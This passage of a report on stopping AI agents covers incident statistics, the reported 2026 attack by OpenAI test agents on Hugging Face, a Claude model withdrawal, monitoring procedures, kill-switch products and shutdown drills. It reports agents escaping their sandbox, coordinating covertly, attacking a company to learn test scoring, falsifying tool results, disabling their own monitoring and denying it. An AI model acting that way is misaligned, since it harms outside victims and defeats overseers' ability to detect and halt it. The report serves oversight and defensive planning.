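Some rules work even when everyone knows them. A bank can refuse every payment above €50,000 whether or not it publishes the limit. A company can also announce that it randomly checks one in four payments to new accounts. Someone who sends four forged invoices then has a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of getting them all through, and knowing the rule doesn't improve those odds. But a single forgery still has a 75% chance of getting through, so random checks work best against repeated attempts.

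If providers disclose thresholds only to auditors, everyone else has to trust the auditors. Perez would match each person's access to their role and protect confidential material, but he would not let a provider block scrutiny just by calling something sensitive. He also wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and contest findings.

Unfixed weaknesses are the hardest case. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attacked Anthropic's system for three weeks and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which now have patches. Publishing details of the others would help attackers, but keeping their existence secret would leave customers relying on protection that auditors know to be faulty. A company could disclose that weaknesses remain and publish the details once it has fixed them. Until then, customers would know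 to be careful but couldn't judge how serious the weaknesses were.

### Giving reasons to the people affected

People affected by a stop have a stronger claim to an explanation than the general public. A supplier whose payment a company has paused needs to know whether the money is coming, and customers of a withdrawn model need to know whether to switch to another. But a precise explanation may reveal a weakness that others could exploit, or evidence that a government wants to keep secret.

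Most of what these people need isn't secret. The company could tell the supplier when the pause began, who ordered it, that it concerns a change of bank details, when the next decision is due and how to object, without revealing how it spotted the change. An independent reviewer with the power to end the pause could see the remaining evidence.

The reviewer can't entirely replace the person affected, though. A genuine supplier might be able to prove that it changed banks last month, but it won't know to do that unless someone mentions the account. In the dispute over the June 2026 withdrawal, Anthropic could answer the government's claim about its models' safeguards because the claim was specific. A bare reference to national security would have been much harder to contest.

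An agent's victims also need an explanation to protect themselves. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, argues that the October practices neglect them. According to the article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after OpenAI's agents breached a government system. A victim that deleted its logs after 60 days would by then have lost its logs of the breach.

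Not every delay of this kind is due to secrecy. The same article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. It recommends that potential victims keep their own logs for longer and treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than evidence. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is good because it leaves victims with logs to check even if the developer won't explain what happened.

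### How much of the conflict preparation can remove

On one view, most of these problems come from poor timing and design. Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, told the NIST workshop that teams that respond well "aren't faster" but did the necessary work beforehand. The example of the payments company supports this view. If the company can pause its agents in a second, keeps its logs on another machine and holds payments to new accounts, it can stop the agents quickly and still find out what happened.

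Preparation helps much less when the same information is useful both to people checking the company and to people trying to evade its controls. For example, knowing an alarm threshold lets an auditor judge the company, but it also lets a forger avoid detection. Publishing the threshold later doesn't solve this if the company is still using it. The company can share it only with selected people, but then everyone else has to trust them.

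The evidence may also become less reliable as models become more capable. Perez cites Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company acknowledges that AI systems might do much of the research behind future risk assessments and might be able to obscure the evidence. Anthropic therefore calls for very high standards of evidence. Perez replies that a high standard is a poor safeguard against a system that can obscure the evidence. This seems right unless people can check the evidence independently.

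An ordinary company running agents can probably avoid most of the conflict. Developers who depend on a model's reasoning to detect danger, and governments that order shutdowns based on secret evidence, can avoid much less of it.

### Stop first, explain by a deadline

A practical rule for the remaining cases is to stop first and explain by a deadline. Lu takes this approach to checking whether a shutdown has worked. If unsafe activity requires an immediate stop, the checks should follow the shutdown rather than delay it. The payments company might set these deadlines:

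1. **Immediately:** The clerk pauses the agents and writes a sentence about what prompted the decision.
2. **Within an hour:** A second person reads the record and decides whether to keep, narrow, widen or end the pause.
3. **Within a day:** The company tells affected suppliers what has happened to their payments and how to object.
4. **Within a month:** The company explains the cause and corrects any mistakes in its earlier notices.

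The clerk's sentence matters because someone who explains a decision later may choose the reasons that make it look best. Separate deadlines also make sense because evidence arrives over time. OpenAI (2026) linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, disclosed the incident the next day, updated its account on 29 July and published a technical report on 26 August. Perez notes that the first account described a single system straying from its task, whereas the later reports described many agents working together.

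If OpenAI had waited for the fuller explanation, the public would have waited more than five weeks to learn whose agents were responsible. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a company can acceptably change its early account if it publishes dated corrections.

It is less clear what should happen if nobody explains the stop in time. Perez proposes that government orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows that they are still necessary, which would prevent an emergency order from becoming a permanent ban. But if a company's own pause also expired, a dangerous agent could restart because a report was late. A company should keep the pause in force and pass the overdue decision to someone more senior or independent. The AI Kill Switch Act would keep government orders in force while a company challenges them. The company could ask for reconsideration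 within 48 hours, and the government would have to decide within five days.

Stopping an agent first is wrong when the stop itself is dangerous. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when an agent stops sending it a regular signal. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the agent provides a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first. Perez suggests that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing.

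In these cases, the operator needs to know what depends on the agent before stopping it, but can wait to learn why it misbehaved. Companies can work out the dependencies in advance. Saul recommends a decision tree that shows what a team can isolate without disrupting essential work and the consequences of doing nothing.

Suppose an agent that controls a town's water pumps starts raising the pressure, and it would take ten minutes to put a person in control. Stopping the agent at once might cut off the water, but leaving it running might burst a pipe. The operator should first limit the pressure with a control the agent can't change, then hand the pumps over to a person and stop the agent. If there is no such control, the operator has to judge whether ten minutes of rising pressure would be worse than ten minutes without water.

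## How stops have worked in real incidents

Staged tests can show how a stop might fail, but not how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. Perez studied this using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In about four out of five incidents, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm.

### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez used the database as it stood in May 2026, with 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his questions. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each classified the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

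He counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots off duty within days, but the harm was already complete, so this counts as no stop. By that standard, 972 incidents (80.1%) had no stop. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
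|---|---|
| A developer or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Built-in stops were the least common, at 13%. More often, someone with power over the system decided to end its use. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch, after it began producing racist posts. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

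Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the other 972 systems. He found no case where a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 incidents, somebody had a switch or a legal power and didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. In 506 of these, nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use existing technology, and in the other 126, the technology was missing. His typical example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

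The pattern reverses for agentic systems. Of the 35 agentic incidents where a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology for one. Still, there are two reasons to doubt that companies running agents mainly need better stopping tools.

Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic. The 30 technical gaps involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. Six software cases are too few to support much of a conclusion about agents that pay invoices or write code.

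The second is that failing to use a stop was more common for agentic systems than lacking one. The database has 120 agentic incidents, and a stop was used in about 32% of them, or 38. If 35 of the remaining 82 had no stop available, the other 47 had one that nobody used. Perez doesn't draw attention to this figure, but it follows from his totals.

People were nevertheless more likely to stop agentic systems than non-agentic ones, which had a stop rate of 18%. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

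### How far to trust the figures

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some of this agreement would happen by luck. Perez therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

For the type of stop, kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement: (0.80 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46. Chance agreement is this high because most incidents have the same answer, "no stop". For feasibility, kappa was 0.32, which implies about 41% agreement by chance. The models' agreement was therefore a little less than halfway between chance and perfect on the type of stop, and about a third of the way on feasibility.

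Perez settled most disagreements by rules he had set in advance and decided the agentic and physical cases himself. He also checked 24 difficult incidents on which the two models agreed, and changed the answer in 5. The models can evidently make the same mistake, but the error rate for the whole set is probably lower because he deliberately chose hard cases.

The evidence that overall stops fail mostly for lack of authority is weaker than the evidence that they are rare. Perez has no agreement figure for the split between 506 legal and 126 technical gaps. His rules also classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, although he accepts that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible. Classifying those incidents as technical would give a very different ratio.

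The database also covers only publicly reported incidents. If the payments company's harness blocks a forged invoice, nobody is likely to report it. The database includes near misses, but routine successes will mostly be missing, so a company can't use the 80% figure to estimate how often its own stops will fail.

### July 2026: the attack on Hugging Face

Two stops in the summer of 2026 are too recent to be in Perez's data, but they are much better documented than most of the incidents in it. The more complicated one began when OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards switched off.

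The test launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

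This is the sequence, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds a compromised internal service, takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
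| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to start halting the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining uses of the research model and its relatives |

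OpenAI therefore had three chances to prevent the attack, and it took the third. The stop on 5 July was a sensible response to a break-in. Staff preserved the service's storage as evidence, rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the new runs used a research model that had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Its agents probably tried the same things again because training had rewarded those actions. Ending the old runs and revoking their credentials couldn't remove what the model had learned.

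OpenAI fixed the security fault and restarted the tests without understanding the agents' behaviour. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realise how significant the messages between agents were, even though another team had seen such messages in May. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

### What Hugging Face could see and halt

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that took many thousands of actions. The company could see little beyond what the agents did on its own systems. It had nobody it could ask to stop them, so it cut their network access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

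The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 58 hours from the first break-in to the last recorded action, from early on a Saturday to Monday afternoon. Several of the company's security tools produced signals during that time. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report, they were too weakly connected to give a single picture of the attack, and the alerts didn't get a high enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

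Hugging Face also needed a good record to identify the stolen credentials. An ordinary search of its logs found only a quarter of the passwords and keys it later recovered by decoding the agents' traffic. Relying on the first search might have left many stolen credentials in use. A company can reduce this risk by replacing every credential the agents could have reached, and Hugging Face did begin a broader replacement as a precaution.

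The cut probably wasn't the only thing that ended the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator it could identify. It doesn't know why. Activity then fell sharply, though the agents had also found little of use to them. Still, about 5,000 of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place on 12 and 13 July, so the remaining agents could do a lot without those coordinators.

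The damage was smaller than one might expect from the number of actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's statement, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five were apparently connected with the tests. But the agents also downloaded some of Hugging Face's private code. Blocking the agents at Hugging Face left them free to continue inside OpenAI.

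### What OpenAI could see and halt

OpenAI, by contrast, held the agents' messages and reasoning and could end their runs, but it didn't know they had attacked anyone. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI and at first had no apparent link to Hugging Face. OpenAI began halting the test 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, about eleven times the 30-minute limit it later adopted. During that delay, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account.

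Besides halting the runs, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, all in the first hours of 20 July. Later that day, OpenAI blocked the test from starting again. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but it then found another saved version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The complete stop took ten days from the alert, mainly because OpenAI first had to find everything that needed stopping.

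The credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files linked the two investigations, as did the name of an OpenAI server that Hugging Face had seen during its own. Neither had been enough by itself. An agent ID that Hugging Face could read might have settled the question a week earlier, but agents trying to avoid detection would have had a reason to hide it.

### How reliable the accounts are

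Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings. Staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, but OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the company's response from METR's investigation.

The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Most were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified tool results. All the falsified results METR found were small, obvious tests, though it acknowledges it could have missed more convincing ones.

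METR had far too much material for people to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The broad story is still fairly reliable because OpenAI's and Hugging Face's separate records agree on the main dates, but individual anecdotes about what the agents were thinking are less reliable.

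### June 2026: the withdrawal of two Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 and released it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, through a programme it ran with the US government.

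Three days later, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. Its ban on foreign nationals applied even to those who worked at Anthropic. The government has not published the directive or its legal basis. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

Besides disagreeing with the government about the demonstrated way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. Since the government disclosed no specific finding, outsiders can't tell which side was right. If other models could do the same things, withdrawing these two would have reduced the danger only slightly. The lack of demonstrated harm is Anthropic's weakest argument, because a model can be dangerous before anyone has used it to do harm.

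Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, because a method of getting around the safeguards works equally well for an American. If Anthropic had carried out the order exactly, the weakness would have remained open to many people. The complete withdrawal closed it, but also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders whom the government had helped to choose, and presumably interrupted agents in the middle of ordinary work.

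The return of access was more careful than the withdrawal. Perez cites a New York Times report of 26 June that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5. Access to the public model began to return on 30 June, a day before the worldwide relaunch, once Anthropic's filter for the demonstrated method was ready. The filter addressed the weakness itself and was much more precise than the original order, but it wasn't ready on 12 June. A brief withdrawal while Anthropic built the filter would be easier to defend than a 19-day withdrawal based on evidence the public never saw.

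### Comparing the stops

The July attack involved two separate stops, one by the victim and one by the company running the agents:

| | Hugging Face blocks the agents | OpenAI halts its agents | Anthropic withdraws its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 58 hours from the first break-in to the last action | 5½ hours from the alert to the first halt; ten days to the last | Reportedly 90 minutes to comply |
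| Precision | The agents' access to Hugging Face | One test, then every use of a family of research models | Every user of two models |
| Evidence | Hugging Face's own logs | OpenAI's alerts and logs, later matched with Hugging Face's | A demonstrated weakness whose importance was in dispute |
| Authority | Control of its own systems | Control of its own systems | A government directive with no published legal basis |

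The times aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's 90 minutes began once the government had told the company which models to withdraw. Hugging Face and OpenAI had to discover the problem first, which took most of the time in July. Discovery can take much longer, as when OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal in June.

In both cases, a narrower stop would have required information collected before the emergency. Anthropic had no way to check nationality, and OpenAI had no complete list of where its research model was running. OpenAI's broad stop affected its own researchers, whereas Anthropic's affected the public. A company can therefore reasonably stop its internal tests on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a product.

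Neither company was delayed in July by a lack of authority, since neither needed permission to protect or halt its own systems. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Prosecution might encourage companies to be more careful, but it comes too late to stop an agent. On 5 July, OpenAI had the authority and the means to keep its tests closed, and it had evidence of a serious break-in. It reopened them two days later because the people in charge hadn't understood what the agents were doing.

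## What developers provide and how a stop is tested

Since the July attack, OpenAI has required staff to pause an activity that sets off an alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### OpenAI's procedure since July 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the agent's reasoning, tool use and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the runs themselves.

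Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored mainly its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

The weak point is that the agents still keep running if nobody responds to a page. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company is working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer quickly. The company was also still deciding which kinds of behaviour require which response, and who may order a pause or approve a restart.

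OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. This makes good sense for research, where a false stop usually ruins only part of an experiment. When OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents for five months, no real conversation reached the highest alert level, so an automatic stop at that level would not have interrupted anyone. Cybersecurity tests would probably trigger more false stops, because agents in those tests are supposed to carry out attacks.

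The procedure also depends on a working monitor. OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one agent later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A run should therefore stop when its monitor stops reporting, just as an agent on a lease stops when nobody renews the lease.

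### How good the evidence is

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. When the company replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if staff had then taken 5½ hours to begin a halt, as they did on 19 July, they would have begun it about a day before the breach.

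But OpenAI tested its own monitor on a past attack it had studied closely, so the replay is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar attack.

An alert also doesn't stop anything by itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the alert in June didn't end the test. The new rule might have changed that. Staff had confirmed that agents were misusing an internal service, so they couldn't have called the alarm false, though they might still have argued that the misuse was harmless. The rule would be stronger if it required a pause for every true alarm, even if the cause seemed harmless.

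A case in September is better evidence because the monitor was running at the time. Business Today reports that a model in training used a network fault to reach the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later. At one action every two seconds, an agent could take 540 actions in those 18 minutes, which don't include the time needed to decide on a stop and carry it out.

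OpenAI has shown that it can stop many runs at once. Immediately after the July attack, it paused every research-cluster run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then carefully reviewed them one by one, and a significant number of Astra's workloads were still paused on 18 August. A company has to stop this much only if it can't tell which runs are dangerous. Later that month, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt particular kinds of test.

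### What other developers publish

According to Axios, Anthropic's work on monitoring is mostly about whether an AI monitor can spot sabotage, rather than shutting systems down automatically. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. In its coding agent, the harness also ends the process if actions are repeatedly blocked and no user is present.

Axios says the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but this figure is too generous for a single attempt. Of the 40 simulated attacks, the monitor caught 8 every time and missed 20 every time, so it caught each of the other 12 in between one and nine of the ten trials. The average catch rate per trial therefore lies between these limits:

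- **Lowest:** (8 + 12 × 0.1) ÷ 40 = 23%
- **Highest:** (8 + 12 × 0.9) ÷ 40 = 47%

The 50% figure holds only if catching an attack in any of the ten trials counts as catching it. A company that monitors each run once should expect the lower rate, though Anthropic specially designed these attacks and ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal. Perez objects that it addresses the pace of development, not how to stop a system already operating. OpenAI's procedure partly addresses this for its own experiments, but it is unclear how the 30-minute rule would apply to an agent a customer is running. OpenAI is adding the procedure to its incident-response plan and says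 it will also revise its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, compared what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They read public documents and asked the companies for corrections, but didn't test the agents:

| What the Index records | Agents out of 30 |
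|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop | 4 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No monitoring of use, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A documented sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| Documented safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

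The four agents without a documented stop are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. They may still have one, since the Index records only what developers disclose. A documented stop may be too broad to be much use. Some business platforms can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so the payments company would have to halt its invoice readers to stop one payment agent. Users of the browser agents Comet and Browser Use can't easily intervene before a task finishes.

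Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reported the most about safety. Google also published a safety report specifically for its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use agent, which is rare. But none of Google's agents had documented outside testing. The three agents that did were Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex.

The Index also shows that outsiders can struggle to identify an agent they want to block. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying details that a website can check, and six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs each request cryptographically, which lets a website confirm which product sent the request, though not necessarily which customer was using it.

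These findings describe agents as of the end of 2025, so they don't include any stops that developers added after the July attack.

### A commercial stop and its limits

Companies can buy several products for stopping agents, including MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch. Its documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes two controls on a *model proxy*, a server that passes an agent's calls to a model. One control checks for problems such as leaks of personal data and flags the agent when it finds one. The other blocks the agent's access to the proxy after a person reviews the flag and decides to quarantine the agent. The person can later restore access, and the system logs both decisions.

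The payments company would first have to register each agent, give each one a verifiable identity and install both controls on every proxy. Both controls have to identify agents in the same way, or the system may flag one identity and try to block another. If nobody sets detection rules, the first control lets everything through without raising an alarm. By default, it waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem. If a reviewer missed the first alert, an agent acting every two seconds could take 1,800 actions before the next alert.

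Axios describes the product as blocking credentials, but the documentation describes it as blocking access to models. The payment agent's bank credential would therefore remain valid unless someone cancelled it separately. Programs the agent had already launched might also keep running.

MuleSoft says in its launch announcement that a quarantine works across every model proxy at once, but according to the documentation, it works only on proxies where the customer has installed the control. If the proxy for the customer's backup model doesn't have it, the harness could switch to that model and carry on.

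The announcement also says that restoring an agent returns it to exactly the state it was in before the stop, without manual data repair. This could be a problem if the outside world has changed. Suppose the clerk pays invoice 312 by hand while the payment agent is in quarantine. The restored agent may still have that invoice on its list and pay it again.

Other products use the name "kill switch" for different things. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports the maker's claim that its "AI Kill Switch" can revoke one agent's access while the others keep running. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that stops an agent from repeatedly processing the same record and running up charges. This helps control costs but wouldn't stop an agent that paid a different forged invoice each time. Buyers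 should therefore ask what a product cuts off and test it with their own agents.

### A stand-down drill for 25 agents

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should run a *stand-down drill* before giving agents access to their systems. The drill tests whether agents lose their access and stop all activity when someone orders them to. The article also recommends testing agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together.

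The payments company could run the drill on its 25 agents as follows:

1. **Start real tasks.** The agents process invoices as usual, but the payments go between test accounts. Someone also adds work that could outlast the agents, such as a queued invoice and a payment scheduled for the next hour.
2. **Issue the stop.** The operator uses the normal emergency control while payments are in flight. The agents get no warning that it is a drill.
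3. **Time the last action.** The company takes this from the bank's records, because an agent's own log may miss a late payment.
4. **Check credentials and queues.** Someone tries each credential from another machine. The test continues until the last token should have expired and the scheduled payment should have run.
5. **Account for every agent.** The company compares its register with the machines' lists of running programs and the model provider's usage records. An agent it can't find counts as a failure.
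6. **Inspect the record.** A person who didn't run the drill works out what each agent was doing when the stop came, then compares the answer with the bank's records.
7. **Restart.** The agents return in stages, and the company checks that no cancelled work resumes and no payment goes out twice.

The slowest agent's stopping time matters more than the average. Suppose the operator orders the stop at 14:00:00 and 24 agents halt within 10 seconds, but one misses the message. Its last payment reaches the bank at 14:04:40, shortly before its credential expires. The company could truthfully say that 96% of its agents stopped almost at once, but the remaining agent had 280 seconds, enough time for 140 actions.

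A harder drill should include faults. The company could block the stop message to one sub-agent, switch off the monitor or make the usual operator unavailable. It should also leave the backup model connected, since disconnecting it beforehand would make the test easier than a real emergency.

The drill should test people as well as software. In some runs, the company should send staff an alarm without telling them what to do, then record both the time from the alarm to the stop order and the time from the order to the last action. A fast stop doesn't help much if nobody orders it for five hours, and the second measurement alone would miss that delay.

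### Published results and what a pass proves

No developer discussed here appears to have published results from a full drill of this kind. OpenAI's replay and Anthropic's simulated attacks test whether a monitor detects trouble, and KILLBENCH tests whether text on a web page halts a single agent. Zhan and colleagues' stress test of 63 agents comes closer because it measured harmful actions after the alerts, but it didn't include a company's staff deciding whether to stop the agents. MuleSoft advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent outside live operations, which is sensible but doesn't show how its product performs on a group of agents.

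OpenAI's response in July happened to provide some of the same measurements. The first halt came 5½ hours after the alert, and the last came ten days after it. A drill with those results would have been a clear failure, but it would have revealed, at little risk, that the company had no complete list of where the model was running.

Even a long run of passed drills leaves considerable doubt about a stop's reliability. If a stop fails 14% of the time and each drill is independent, it has about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of passing 20 drills in a row. Twenty passes therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate slightly below 14%. To show with the same confidence that the stop fails less than 1% of the time, the company would need about 300 consecutive passes. It could automate the technical part of the drill and run it every night, but it can't test its staff's judgement that often.

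Repeating the drill also doesn't test conditions that it leaves out. Agents may behave differently if they can tell they are being tested, and a test bank may cancel payments that a real bank would send. The company should therefore ask the real bank how cancellations work, and use controls that don't depend on the agents' cooperation.

A pass also applies only to the system the company tested. If the company adds a backup model or lets agents schedule their own jobs, it should repeat the drill before using the new version with real money.

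## Who may order a stop, and what law requires

A company can usually stop its own agents without permission. The law matters more when the company doesn't want to stop them, doesn't realise it should, or is being attacked by someone else's agents. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how organisations should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when the system may run again.

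Perez did the survey to support his own proposals for reform, and a simple count gives a narrow rule the same weight as a law that covers a continent. But the main texts mostly support his findings.

### The EU AI Act

The best-known requirement is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, under which people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state condition is valuable because a button that left customer records half moved between two databases wouldn't clearly satisfy it. But Perez points out that requirements like this rarely specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

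Other articles answer some of these questions. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that cover the system's limits, its human oversight and how to read its logs |
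| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Make it possible for overseers to halt the system in a safe state |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Suspend use if the system may present a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain to people significantly affected by a decision what part the system played in it |

Article 26(5) comes closest to a duty to stop an AI system. A deployer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. But a payment the system had already queued could remain after the suspension, and the article doesn't require anyone to check for one.

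The logging duty in Article 12 is also limited. It concerns events and doesn't expressly mention a model's reasoning, so a harness that recorded only tool calls and results might comply, leaving investigators with a record of what an agent did but not why.

All of this applies only to high-risk systems, mainly those used in listed areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so the payments company would probably have none of these duties. If the company used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would be covered. Unlike a rejected supplier, a rejected applicant could then ask for an explanation.

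The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet either. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it also applies only to high-risk systems, so people probably cannot make much use of it before those dates.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can already ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Such a measure would only cut agents off from the model service.

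Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez argues that this law, like the EU's stop button provision, still treats stopping as a matter of having the right switch, and that it is harder to decide who may use the switch and on what evidence.

### What the US government can do now

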